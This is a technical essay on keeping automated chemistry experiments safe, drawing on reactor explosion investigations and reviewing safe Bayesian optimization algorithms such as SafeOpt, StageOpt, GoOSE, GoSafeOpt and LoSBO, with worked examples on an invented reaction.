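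A laboratory often knows a limit only if it has done enough testing beforehand. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, describes instruments that need only a few milligrams of a material to find the temperature at which it decomposes. It would be reckless to let an optimizer find that temperature by running experiments in the main vessel.

### Limits on settings and limits during a run

The formula T₀ + 50c limits the settings, so software can check them before the run. During the run, the laboratory also needs limits on conditions inside the vessel, such as temperature and pressure. A run can start with acceptable settings and still become dangerous if a stirrer stops or a probe is in the wrong place.

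Some recipes are safe only if the laboratory controls the state of the reaction as it runs. Suppose a recipe needs a total of 2 mol/L of reagent, which the pump adds slowly to a vessel at 60 °C. If most of the reagent reacts as it arrives, little is left to react if cooling fails. *Investigation into Maximum Temperature of Synthesis Reaction and Accumulation in Isothermal Semibatch Processes* describes a mathematical model of this arrangement, in which the peak temperature depends on the process temperature and the largest amount of unreacted material. If we ignore the change in volume, the invented reaction stays within its limit as long as the vessel never holds more than 0.82 mol/L of unreacted reagent.

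A thermometer can't measure that amount, so the software has to estimate it. It takes what the pump has added and subtracts what has reacted, which it estimates from the heat given off. Lowering the temperature can increase the danger, because the reaction slows down and unreacted reagent builds up. The calculated peak also assumes that the feed stops immediately when cooling fails, according to a glossary from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher. If the pump keeps running, the limit of 0.82 mol/L no longer protects the vessel.

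The limit must therefore include the response. The *STPA Handbook* writes such constraints as "if the hazard occurs, then" followed by the required response. For the invented reaction, if cooling fails, the pump must stop and the heater must switch off. T2's operating procedures had once included instructions for a loss of cooling, but the version in use on the day of the explosion did not. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem. The reactor burst ten minutes later. The operator had probably turned off the heating already, as the procedure required, but the reaction kept heating itself.

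A response can also come too late. T2's reactor had a disk designed to burst and release pressure at 400 pounds per square inch. The CSB's tests showed that the reaction could set off a second, far more violent one, which heated the mixture by about 1,300 °C per minute. Once that began, a disk set at 400 probably would not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disk set at 75 would probably have relieved the pressure during the first reaction and prevented the second. T2 had chosen its disk based only on the gas produced in normal operation.

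### Unexpected reactions

T2's second reaction, between sodium and the solvent, began at about 199 °C. The owner who developed the process reported that test temperatures never went above 193 °C, so no number of those tests could have revealed the reaction.

The formula for the invented reaction has the same weakness, because it counts the heat of only one reaction. If the software switches to a solvent that reacts with the reagent, the formula will still give a result, which may be far too low. A laboratory should do a new hazard analysis whenever the solvent changes, even if all the temperatures and concentrations stay the same.

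Keeping a reactor within its normal operating conditions does not guarantee safety either. CSB's *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025) describes tests on the ingredients of a caramel colouring made in a reactor that exploded. The mixture began to decompose at about 108 °C, releasing carbon dioxide. Chemical Facility Security News (2025) quotes the update's finding that a runaway reaction was possible even within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure.

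Prach and Zhao point out that if a reaction produces gas, the pressure may reach its limit before the liquid boils. The invented mixture releases gas when it decomposes, so its vessel needs a pressure sensor and a pressure limit as well as the 101 °C limit.

Limiting the quantity helps even when nobody knows what the mixture will do. ESCIS gives 2,000 kJ/kg as the energy of a highly energetic decomposition, so 5 grams could release 10 kJ. A laboratory can set a maximum quantity and choose a shield that withstands the worst plausible release from that quantity, without predicting which reaction will cause it.

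### Hazards with no usable sensor

Some hazards have a clear physical cause that the equipment cannot detect. For example, *PREVENT* notes that a mobile robot's sensors can miss a contaminated glove in its path. Writing "no contaminated gloves on the floor" as an inequality would not help, because the software would have no measurement to put into it.

Mocellin and colleagues divide safeguards into five kinds, three of which can work without a sensor. A laboratory can reduce the hazard itself, for example by using less of a toxic chemical, put distance between the hazard and people, or build in a passive barrier such as a tray that catches spills. The other two kinds are active devices, such as alarms and interlocks, and procedures for people to follow. For the glove, the best available safeguard may be a procedure in which a person inspects the floor before the robot moves. This makes the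 laboratory less autonomous, and whoever lists the campaign's limits should state that openly instead of leaving the hazard out.

### Sensors that report the wrong vessel

A wrong reading can be more dangerous than no reading, because nothing triggers the software to stop. In the July 2017 fire at the University of Chicago, the hot plate was responding to a probe that was not in that hot plate's oil bath. A wider margin would not have helped, because the probe was not measuring the oil's temperature. The university recommended marking wires with coloured tape and always watching the first stage of heating.

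An automated laboratory could do a similar check before adding any reagent. It could warm one vessel slightly and confirm that only that vessel's probe responds, then repeat this for the others. During a run, it could switch off any heater that has been on for several minutes without a temperature rise at its probe. Robots move vessels, so a check done at the start of the day may no longer be valid a few hours later.

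These checks would not have caught the August incident in a different Chicago laboratory, where the probe did warm up but lagged about 60 K behind the sand bath. The invented reaction needs two probes in the mixture itself, so that the equipment can compare their readings. If the readings differ by more than a few degrees, the equipment should stop adding reagent and turn off the heater, even if both are below 101 °C.

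## Algorithms that explore only settings they can show to be safe

The formula for the invented reaction, T₀ + 50c ≤ 101, works only if someone has measured the reaction's heat. If nobody has, the laboratory can't predict how hot a given recipe would get if cooling failed, but it still has to keep that peak temperature at or below 101 °C. It can start from a trusted recipe, measure the heat given off while the cooling works normally, and move to stronger mixtures in steps small enough that each new mixture is very likely to be safe. This is called safe exploration, which means learning about untried settings while keeping every trial within the constraints, usually with a stated probability.

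Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt needs at least one starting setting already known to be safe, a Gaussian process, and a limit on how fast the constraint can change from one setting to the next. Without that limit, a safe trial at one setting would be no evidence that nearby settings are safe.

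### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

In the 2015 version, a single function measures both quality and safety. This suits some medical treatments, where a poor response is also the harm to avoid. It doesn't suit a chemical reaction, where the recipe with the best yield may also be the most dangerous. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, gave each constraint its own function, and the invented reaction needs that version. Let s(x) be the safety margin at setting x, which is 101 °C minus the peak temperature. A setting is safe if s(x) ≥ 0. (The sign is the reverse of the previous section's, to match these papers.)

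After each trial, SafeOpt turns the Gaussian process's mean μ and standard deviation σ for the margin into an interval at every setting:

Qₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x)

A larger multiplier √βₜ widens the interval, which makes the safety check more cautious. SafeOpt keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps all the earlier ones for the same setting, so the bounds never loosen. The resulting lower bound is lₜ(x), the upper bound is uₜ(x), and the distance between them is wₜ(x).

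The certified set then grows outward from settings already in it:

Sₜ = all x′ for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ has lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0

Here d is the distance between two settings, and L is the most the margin can change per unit of distance. The formula takes the worst plausible margin at x and subtracts the most the margin could fall between x and x′. If the result is positive, x′ is safe too.

SafeOpt doesn't consider every certified setting for the next trial. It picks out the possible expanders, where a good result could enlarge the certified set:

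Gₜ = all x in Sₜ for which some x′ outside Sₜ has uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0

It also picks out the possible optima, where the yield could still turn out to be the best. With lᶠ and uᶠ as the bounds on the yield, these are

Mₜ = all x in Sₜ with uᶠₜ(x) ≥ the highest lᶠₜ in Sₜ

If one recipe is sure to yield at least 36%, for example, a recipe that can reach 33% at most drops out. The next trial is the member of either group with the widest interval:

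xₜ = the x in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ with the largest wₜ(x)

SafeOpt uses expanders because a simpler rule can get stuck. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a method that always chose the certified setting with the highest upper bound, using 100 randomly generated functions with 100 starting points each. The simpler method sometimes never tested unpromising settings at the edge of the certified set, so it missed better ones beyond them. Both methods very rarely tried an unsafe setting, while ordinary Bayesian optimization tried a number of them.

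### The search in the invented reaction

In this example, the laboratory fixes the temperature at 60 °C and the software chooses only the concentration. The starting recipe uses 0.40 mol/L of reagent and peaks at 80 °C, 21 K under the limit. The laboratory knows this peak to within 3 K, so the margin is at least 18 K. The chemists are confident that the peak rises by at most 60 K for each additional mol/L. The true figure is 50 K, but they don't know that. The concentration can therefore rise by 18/60 = 0.30 mol/L, so settings up to 0.70 mol/L are certified as safe.

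The starting recipe is still a possible expander, since its margin could be as large as 24 K, enough to certify 0.80 mol/L. But its interval is only 6 K wide. An untried setting at the edge has a much wider one, so suppose the software tests 0.70 next and continues in the same way:

| Concentration tested (mol/L) | Peak (°C) | Margin (K) | Worst plausible margin (K) | Certified up to (mol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
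| 0.40 | 80 | 21 | 18 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 95 | 6 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 97.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | about 0.76 |

Further steps approach 0.76 mol/L but never pass it. At that concentration the peak temperature is 98 °C, which leaves a margin of 3 K below the temperature limit, equal to the uncertainty. Recipes are actually safe up to 0.82 mol/L, so the search leaves some safe ones untried. If the errors are random, taking four measurements at each setting would halve the uncertainty and move the end point to 0.79 mol/L. Repeating measurements would not correct an instrument that always read 3 K low.

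SafeOpt searches a finite list of settings, so it can stop even earlier. If the settings are 0.01 mol/L apart, each step uses up 0.6 K of margin, and the search ends at 0.75 mol/L, where only 0.5 K is left. The choice of rate limit matters more. With a limit of 120 K per mol/L, SafeOpt would certify settings only up to 0.55 mol/L after the first trial, which wastes time. With a limit of 40 K per mol/L, which is below the true rate, it would certify 0.85 mol/L, where the peak temperature is 102.5 °C.

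### What the theorem promises

The SafeOpt theorem covers the original version, in which one function f must stay at or above a threshold h. It begins by defining how far any search of this kind could get. If an algorithm can learn f only to within an error ε, it can extend a set S to

Rε(S) = S ∪ {x : some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h}

Repeating this until it adds no new settings gives the reachable region R̄ε(S₀), where S₀ is the starting set. The highest value of f in that region is the reachable optimum, f*ε. In the reaction, with an error of 3 K, the reachable region ends at 0.76 mol/L.

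The theorem assumes the following:

- f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and ‖f‖² ≤ B, where the norm measures how rough f is under the Gaussian process's similarity rule.
- The measurement noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and it never exceeds a fixed size.
- The starting set is not empty, and every setting in it is safe.
- The multiplier follows βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ), where γₜ is the most information that t trials could give about f.

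Let x̂ₜ be the certified setting with the highest lower bound after t trials. Then for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, these two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

1. f(xₜ) ≥ h for every trial t ≥ 1.
2. f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*ε − ε for every t ≥ t*.

Here t* is the smallest positive whole number that satisfies

t* / (βₜ* γₜ*) ≥ C₁(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

with C₁ = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²), where σ is the noise level and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that a search with perfect measurements could reach.

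With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that no trial in the whole campaign breaks the limit, however many trials there are. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 5% risk on each trial. The guarantee about quality is weaker because it covers only the reachable region. It doesn't cover a better recipe at 0.80 mol/L or in a separate safe area.

The safety guarantee holds from the first trial, but the quality guarantee can take impractically long to apply. For a problem with 80 reachable settings, noise and target error both a tenth of f's typical variation, δ = 0.05, and γ held at 1, which is generous, the formula for t* gives roughly 100 billion trials. The same formulas make the interval on the first trial about 90 standard deviations wide on each side, and with intervals that wide, the certified set would hardly grow.

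Later work tightened the multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues use √βₙ = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), with γ evaluated for the measurements made so far. But they set the multiplier to 2 in their experiments and note that a fixed value roughly limits the risk per trial, not over the whole campaign. A two-standard-deviation bound is wrong in the dangerous direction about 2.3% of the time, so if 30 trials all sat exactly at the edge it allows, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%.

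### Separate constraints, tested on a drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues' version, SafeOpt-MC, certifies a setting as safe only if it satisfies every constraint. Its theorem extends the original's guarantees to all the constraints at once. The laboratory must measure every constrained quantity in every trial and find a starting setting that satisfies all the constraints. Choosing the widest interval also becomes awkward because the intervals have different units, such as kelvins for temperature and percentage points for yield. The usual fix is to divide each interval's width by that quantity's typical variation.

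They also give a version that needs no rate limit L and relies on the Gaussian process alone. It certifies any setting whose lower bounds are all at or above zero. They prove that this version is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but they do not prove that it explores the whole reachable region.

They tested that version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a quadrotor. The software tuned two numbers in the drone's position controller, and each trial gave the drone five seconds to move one metre. The permitted range deliberately included values that would certainly crash it. The starting controller was stable but slow, and a trial counted as safe if the drone did not perform significantly worse than it had with that controller. In 30 trials, the software found a much better controller, and every trial was safe. That is encouraging, but if the trials are treated as independent, 30 safe ones are still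 compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% per trial at 95% confidence.

In a second experiment on the same drone, the software tuned a different controller to follow its target position as closely as possible, and the only safety constraint was again on performance. Aggressive settings scored well, but they also amplified noise in the measurements, and the drone had a serious crash. The researchers then limited how fast the drone could rotate to 0.5 radians per second, and the search stopped before it reached the dangerous settings. SafeOpt can certify a setting only against the constraints people give it. In the invented reaction, a minimum yield would likewise be a poor substitute for a limit on peak temperature.

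SafeOpt-MC can also account for conditions that the software doesn't control. After the drone learned to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, the software used those results to find safe settings for higher speeds, up to 1.8 metres per second. A laboratory could treat the temperature of its cooling water the same way, provided it knows at least one safe recipe for every temperature the water might reach. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on SafeOpt-MC to tune communication networks, where trying new settings risks poorer coverage.

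### Spending fewer trials at the edge

SafeOpt alternates between enlarging the certified set and looking for the best setting. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, which separates these tasks. StageOpt first tests only expanders, then switches to ordinary Bayesian optimization inside the certified set once that set stops growing. It therefore doesn't have to compare uncertainty about yield with uncertainty about temperature, and the laboratory can skip measuring yield during the first stage. One theorem guarantees safety and full expansion to a chosen accuracy, and a second guarantees a near-best setting within the expanded set.

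In a ten-week test of StageOpt, a patient with tetraplegia had 564 trials of electrical stimulation through a 32-channel electrode on the spinal cord, aimed at improving grip. The algorithm chose no unsafe stimulation pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices clearly beat the physician's best. But the physicians judged that it took between 300 and 400 trials to cover the whole safe region. At one reaction an hour, a laboratory would need about two weeks to run that many trials before it began searching for a good recipe.

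Much of that effort can be unnecessary. If the best yield in the invented reaction is at 0.50 mol/L, the first trial has already shown that setting to be safe, and there is no need to test 0.75. GoOSE, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), explores only toward settings the optimizer proposes. It can be added to any existing optimizer, including one with no safety features.

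GoOSE keeps a certified set and a larger set of settings that might still prove safe. The optimizer suggests a setting from the larger set. If it suggests 0.50 mol/L, GoOSE runs it at once. If it suggests 0.74, GoOSE first runs 0.70, which extends the certified set to 0.75, and then runs 0.74. If it suggests 0.90, GoOSE runs safe trials until it can rule that setting out, and then the optimizer suggests another. If the equipment has to pass through other settings to reach the one it needs, GoOSE also checks that there is a safe route there and back.

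A theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every setting GoOSE visits is safe. In simulated tests, GoOSE found good settings in fewer trials than SafeOpt or StageOpt, especially with two settings to tune, where the certified set has a longer edge. On simulated Mars terrain, it found a first safe route with 30% of the samples that an earlier safe-exploration method needed. In all these experiments, Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed multiplier of 3 and no rate limit, so they tested a practical version of GoOSE rather than the one in the theorem. The saving also depends on which settings the optimizer suggests. Many optimizers tend to suggest the corners of the range, which would send GoOSE to the edge of the safe region anyway.

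### Safe areas cut off from the start

All these algorithms explore outward from the starting setting, so they can't reach safe settings that lie beyond an unsafe range. Suppose that between 70 and 80 °C, the product of the invented reaction forms a solid that blocks the outlet, but above 80 °C the solid dissolves. A dilute mixture at 90 °C would be safe, but an algorithm starting at 60 °C couldn't get there through settings it had certified as safe. Researchers could supply a second starting recipe at 90 °C if they already knew of a safe one.

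GoSafeOpt, described by Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, looks for such areas by running settings it has not certified and stepping in if a run goes badly. It first explores like SafeOpt. During those safe runs, it records each state the system passes through, along with the settings in use, because those settings would also be safe if the system reached that state in another way. It then tries an uncertified setting and checks the state at short intervals. The run may continue only while some recorded state xₛ, with settings aₛ, satisfies

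l(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ(‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

for every constraint. Here x is the present state, Lₓ limits how fast safety can change from one state to another, and Ξ is the farthest the system can move before the next check. If no recorded state qualifies, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup settings with the largest margin. If the run finishes without a switch, the new setting becomes a starting point for further exploration.

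The theorem again guarantees safe experiments with probability at least 1 − δ, but it requires more assumptions. The system's state must be measurable at regular intervals and must not jump between measurements. The system's future must depend only on its present state. The constraint must apply at each moment, so a limit on the total vapour released over a run would not qualify. An earlier algorithm, *GoSafe* (2021), also explored separate safe areas, but according to Sukhija and colleagues it works poorly on systems that need more than three numbers to describe their state.

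In a simulation of a robot arm, GoSafeOpt found a separate safe area and came very close to the best setting overall, while SafeOpt barely improved on its starting point. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, all of SafeOpt's trials were safe, as were 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's, which had about four unsafe trials in 4,000. Sukhija and colleagues say the failures came during the SafeOpt-like stage and that wider intervals would prevent them but slow the search.

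A robot arm can usually stop or turn back, but a chemical reaction often can't once all the reagent is in the vessel. GoSafeOpt's backup makes more sense when the reagent is fed slowly, because the backup can stop the pump. Even then, it would have to work during the failure that made it necessary.

### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to close the gap between the theorems and the hand-picked multipliers people use in practice. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) calculates its intervals from random noise scenarios, so it doesn't need the information term γ that made SafeOpt's intervals hard to use. Its guarantee holds with probability 1 − ν, and the calculation behind it has confidence 1 − κ. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses a similar technique to draw a band around the entire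 unknown function, and proves that a SafeOpt-style search inside the band meets the constraints with high probability. This line of work is probably the most useful of the recent directions for a laboratory, since a guarantee means little if the software running the equipment uses different intervals from those in the proof. Both methods still need a safe starting set.

The first of these methods also replaces the rate limit L with a limit on the function's roughness. Berkenkamp and colleagues find it more intuitive to choose a similarity rule for the Gaussian process than a rate limit, but Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* that a rate limit is more intuitive than a bound on roughness. The second view seems right for the invented reaction, because a chemist can measure kelvins per mol/L, while the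 roughness norm has no obvious meaning in the lab.

Baumann and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, so ten times as many trials take about 1,000 times as much computation, whereas CoLSafe's computation grows more slowly than the number of trials. CoLSafe guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every trial is safe and that it stops in finite time close to the reachable optimum. In a robot-arm simulation, the set of settings it certified as safe had stopped growing by trial 60, and Baumann and colleagues conclude that it explored significantly faster than SafeOpt.

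The averaging adds an error equal to L times the width of the averaging window. In the reaction, a window of 0.05 mol/L would add up to 3 K, as much as the measurement error. A narrower window reduces this error but includes fewer past trials. Most chemistry campaigns also have little need for the extra speed, since the drone's software took less than a second per trial on an ordinary laptop. The number of settings is a bigger obstacle, and CoLSafe doesn't remove it. With 50 possible values for each of six settings, the list has more than 15 billion entries.

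Other work aims to keep the process safe throughout a run, as well as to choose safe settings. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes a method that looks for a set of states the controller can stay inside. It requires all states and commands to remain within their limits at every future step with probability at least 1 − δ. The controller tries to learn as much as it can within that set. For a reaction with a slow feed, the state would include the amount of unreacted reagent in the vessel.

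*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many possible models of the system from a Gaussian process. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be close to the real system, so a plan that is safe under all of them, with some margin for the remaining error, should be safe in reality. If one draw in 1,000 is close enough, it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including one. According to the paper, the formal guarantee can require a large number of draws, but far fewer gave safe plans in practice. Using fewer draws gives up the formal guarantee, as do the fixed multipliers in SafeOpt experiments.

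### Safe trials or only a safe final answer

Many optimizers that advertise constraints promise something different. They aim to finish with a setting that meets the constraints, but they may break them along the way. A common example, constrained expected improvement, scores each setting by multiplying two numbers:

score(x) = expected improvement at x × probability that x meets the constraints

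Suppose an optimizer scores each recipe by multiplying its expected improvement in yield by its probability of staying within the limits. A recipe expected to improve the yield by 10 percentage points, with a 60% chance of staying within the limits, scores 6. A recipe that is certain to be safe but is expected to improve the yield by only 4 points scores 4. The optimizer runs the first recipe, despite its 40% chance of breaking a limit.

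Sukhija and colleagues compared constrained expected improvement with GoSafeOpt on a simulated task in which a robot arm had to follow a path without hitting a wall. The two performed similarly, but constrained expected improvement averaged more than 15 unsafe trials and GoSafeOpt had none. A laboratory can make the method stricter by refusing any setting with more than a tiny chance of violating a safety limit. The StageOpt researchers did this to match their own algorithm's safety level, allowing a risk of only 0.1% per trial over 100 trials. The method then explored so cautiously that it missed the best setting.

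Unsafe trials are acceptable when the worst result is one the laboratory can afford to repeat. For the invented reaction, the answer depends on the limit:

| Limit | Likely cost of breaking it | Allow unsafe trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Product at least 95% pure | One wasted sample | Yes |
| No solid in the outlet tube | Cleaning, and a pressure rise if the vessel is closed | Only if the vessel can safely relieve the pressure |
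| Peak temperature at most 101 °C | Boiling, decomposition and possibly a burst vessel | No |

Some methods use violations to correct themselves. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) modifies SafeOpt to adjust the width of its intervals after every trial. The modified method keeps a running total that changes by η(err − α), where err is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target violation rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, it takes 19 safe trials to cancel the effect of one violation on the total. This approach is sensible when a violation only wastes a sample, but it would be a bad way to manage runaway heating, where the first violation could destroy the vessel.

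A laboratory can use both approaches in one campaign. For the invented reaction, the software would consider only recipes whose peak temperature is safe under SafeOpt's rules. It could then score each of those recipes by multiplying the expected improvement in yield by the chance of reaching 95% purity, though some samples would still fail the purity requirement.

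## Testing whether a safety guarantee holds

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the laboratory having a safe starting recipe, correct limits on measurement error and on how fast the constraint can change, conditions that stay the same, and few enough settings to search. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the software may run a dangerous experiment.

In the invented reaction at 60 °C, each additional mol/L of reagent raises the peak temperature by 50 K. Suppose the chemists enter an upper bound of 20 K per mol/L into the software instead. The starting recipe of 0.40 mol/L has a margin of at least 18 K, so the software certifies increases of up to 18/20 = 0.90 mol/L as safe, which allows concentrations up to 1.30 mol/L. The peak there would be 60 + 50 × 1.30 = 125 °C, which is 24 K above the limit and 14 K above the solvent's boiling point. Uncertainty is greatest at the edge of the certified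 set, so SafeOpt could choose 1.30 mol/L for its next trial.

Someone watching the vessel might not notice the mistake, because the mixture stays near 60 °C while the cooling works and would reach 125 °C only if the cooling failed. The mistake would show up when the software calculated the margin from the measured heat and got about −24 K at a setting it had certified as safe. A laboratory should stop the campaign after any such result and find out which assumption was wrong.

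### The starting recipe

SafeOpt cannot withdraw a starting setting that turns out to be unsafe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the software sets the lower bound for every starting setting at the safety limit before the first trial. Bounds never loosen, so no later measurement can lower that one. If the measurements contradict it, the new interval for that setting doesn't overlap the old one, and combining the two leaves an empty interval. The software can easily check for this and should stop the campaign when it happens, because an empty interval at any setting means that at least one assumption is false, although it doesn't show which.

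Before the campaign, the laboratory should run the starting recipe several times with the vessel, volume and stock solutions that the campaign will use. T2's small test batches would not have met this standard for its production reactor.

It also helps to start with a weaker mixture than necessary. At 0.20 mol/L the invented reaction has a margin of 31 K, so it would stay safe even with a large error in the heat measurement. The first trial would still certify settings up to about 0.67 mol/L, compared with 0.70 mol/L from the original starting concentration.

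### How fast the constraint can change

The chemists could have rejected the limit of 20 K per mol/L without running a new experiment. With no reagent, the mixture can't heat itself, so its peak temperature is 60 °C. At 0.40 mol/L, they measured a peak of 80 °C, give or take 3 K. The peak therefore rises by at least 17 K over 0.40 mol/L, or 42.5 K per mol/L on average, so any limit below 42.5 K per mol/L must be wrong.

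The same data can't show that the original limit of 60 K per mol/L is high enough, because the peak could rise faster at higher concentrations. For example, the invented mixture begins to decompose at 110 °C, and the heat from this second reaction would make the peak climb more steeply. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, point out that irregular behaviour is most likely in unsafe areas, where a safe campaign collects no data. The limit therefore has to come from outside the campaign, such as from tests on a few milligrams of the mixture, with an allowance for error.

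SafeOpt also needs B, the limit on how irregular the constraint can be, to calculate the multiplier that sets the width of its safety intervals. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, typically a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4, and they tested how this affects safety.

One experiment tested whether Gaussian process intervals with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. It used 100 random functions with a true B of 10, and a Gaussian process was fitted to each of 10,000 noisy data sets per function. On average, the intervals failed for 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets. The number of failures varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

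A failed interval doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran complete searches, again with 100 functions and 10,000 runs on each. They compared ordinary SafeOpt with Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates the multiplier properly from B, the noise and the settings tried so far, and with LoSBO, which doesn't use B.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
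|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The worst-function column matters most to a laboratory, which usually studies one reaction at a time. With the multiplier of 2, the average violation rate was about 4%, but on one function 2,862 of the 10,000 runs broke the limit. A laboratory cannot know beforehand whether its reaction resembles that function.

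With the correct B, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs, but nearly a third of the runs never started exploring. With B set at a quarter of its true value, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function broke the limit, although the software was set to allow a risk of only 1%. Choosing a very large B to be safe would prevent most runs from exploring. Fiedler and colleagues say there is currently no way to work out a numerical value for B from what people realistically know about a practical problem.

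### Safety from two physical limits

LoSBO certifies settings using only the limit L on the rate of change and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a trial at xₜ₋₁ gives the reading yₜ₋₁, the certified set becomes

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x : yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h}

This is SafeOpt's expansion rule, using the reading minus E as the worst plausible value at the tested setting and h as the safety threshold. If L and E are correct, safety is certain, not just probable.

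The search still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next. A poor similarity rule may waste trials, but it can't make the search break the limit. The earlier calculations for the invented reaction use this method, with E = 3 K and L = 60 K per mol/L.

LoSBO's million runs without a violation add little evidence that it is safe, because Fiedler and colleagues gave it correct values of L and E, and the proof already rules out violations in that case. The experiment does show that LoSBO can search well, since it had the best final performance. But it can't show how often a real laboratory would choose L correctly. If L were set at 20 K per mol/L, LoSBO would certify 1.30 mol/L, as SafeOpt does.

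Even so, LoSBO seems the better choice for a hazardous reaction, because its safety doesn't depend on B. There is no proof that it will find the best safe setting, although Fiedler and colleagues saw no case in which it failed to explore. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), lists handling several safety constraints as ongoing work. The invented reaction would need this, because it has both a pressure limit and a temperature limit.

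### Estimating B from data

Some researchers are trying to make B usable by estimating it. After each trial, Tokmak and colleagues' software generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates how irregular each one is. It discards the most irregular ones, up to nearly 80 at the settings they used, and uses the highest remaining value as B. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can raise this value but not lower it.

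In tests on 200 functions with known answers, the method's estimate was too low for two. The method was also used to tune two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and all 30 trials were safe. With the parameters listed for the experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that a campaign has at least an 89% chance of staying safe throughout.

The theorem assumes that the real function's irregularity comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions' irregularity. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the distribution real functions come from, so the random functions are a prior belief about the real one. That belief could be badly wrong for a reaction that behaves smoothly up to 110 °C and then starts to decompose.

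Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate an upper limit on how irregular a function is by fitting a smooth curve through more and more of its points. The curve is never more irregular than the function, and its irregularity approaches the function's as the points get denser, so they extrapolate this trend to estimate the limit. In 16 tests with a known answer, the estimate was at or above the true value 15 times and fell short by less than 0.01% once.

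Reaching this accuracy took up to 513 points for functions of one variable, and the method assumes that every measurement is noise-free and already safe. At one reaction an hour, 513 trials would take three weeks and would include concentrations the laboratory wants to avoid. The method is better suited to computer models. For example, Wenzel and colleagues applied it to the control rule for a simulated stirred-tank reactor, and software can evaluate that rule anywhere without risk. They say the problem still has no general solution.

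### Measurement error

The laboratory could check the error limit of 3 K by filling the vessel with solvent, releasing a known amount of heat with a small electric heater, and comparing the instrument's reading with that amount. Any reading that is off by the equivalent of more than 3 K disproves the limit. This check can also reveal an instrument that always reads low.

The test should cover the larger amounts of heat that later experiments in the campaign will produce. At 0.40 mol/L the reaction heats the mixture by 20 K, so an error of 3 K is 15% of the reading. If the instrument's error grows in proportion to the reading, it could be as large as 5.6 K at 0.75 mol/L, where the rise is 37.5 K and the true margin is only 3.5 K. An electric heater can produce the same heat as the stronger mixture without any reagent in the vessel.

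Repeated runs during the campaign may show that an error limit is too low. If no error exceeds 3 K, two readings at the same setting can differ by at most 6 K, so a larger difference would rule out a 3 K limit.

### Conditions that drift

SafeOpt treats a measurement from the first day as equally valid on the thirtieth. Suppose solvent slowly evaporates from the reagent bottle until the solution is 10% more concentrated than labeled. A recipe that calls for 0.75 mol/L would then use 0.825 mol/L, and the reaction would peak at just over 101 °C, above the limit.

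Rerunning the starting recipe at intervals is a common precaution, but here it would probably miss the change, because the peak temperature at a nominal 0.40 mol/L would rise by only 2 K, less than the measurement error. It would be better to measure the concentration in the bottle directly or to rerun a recipe near the edge of the certified set.

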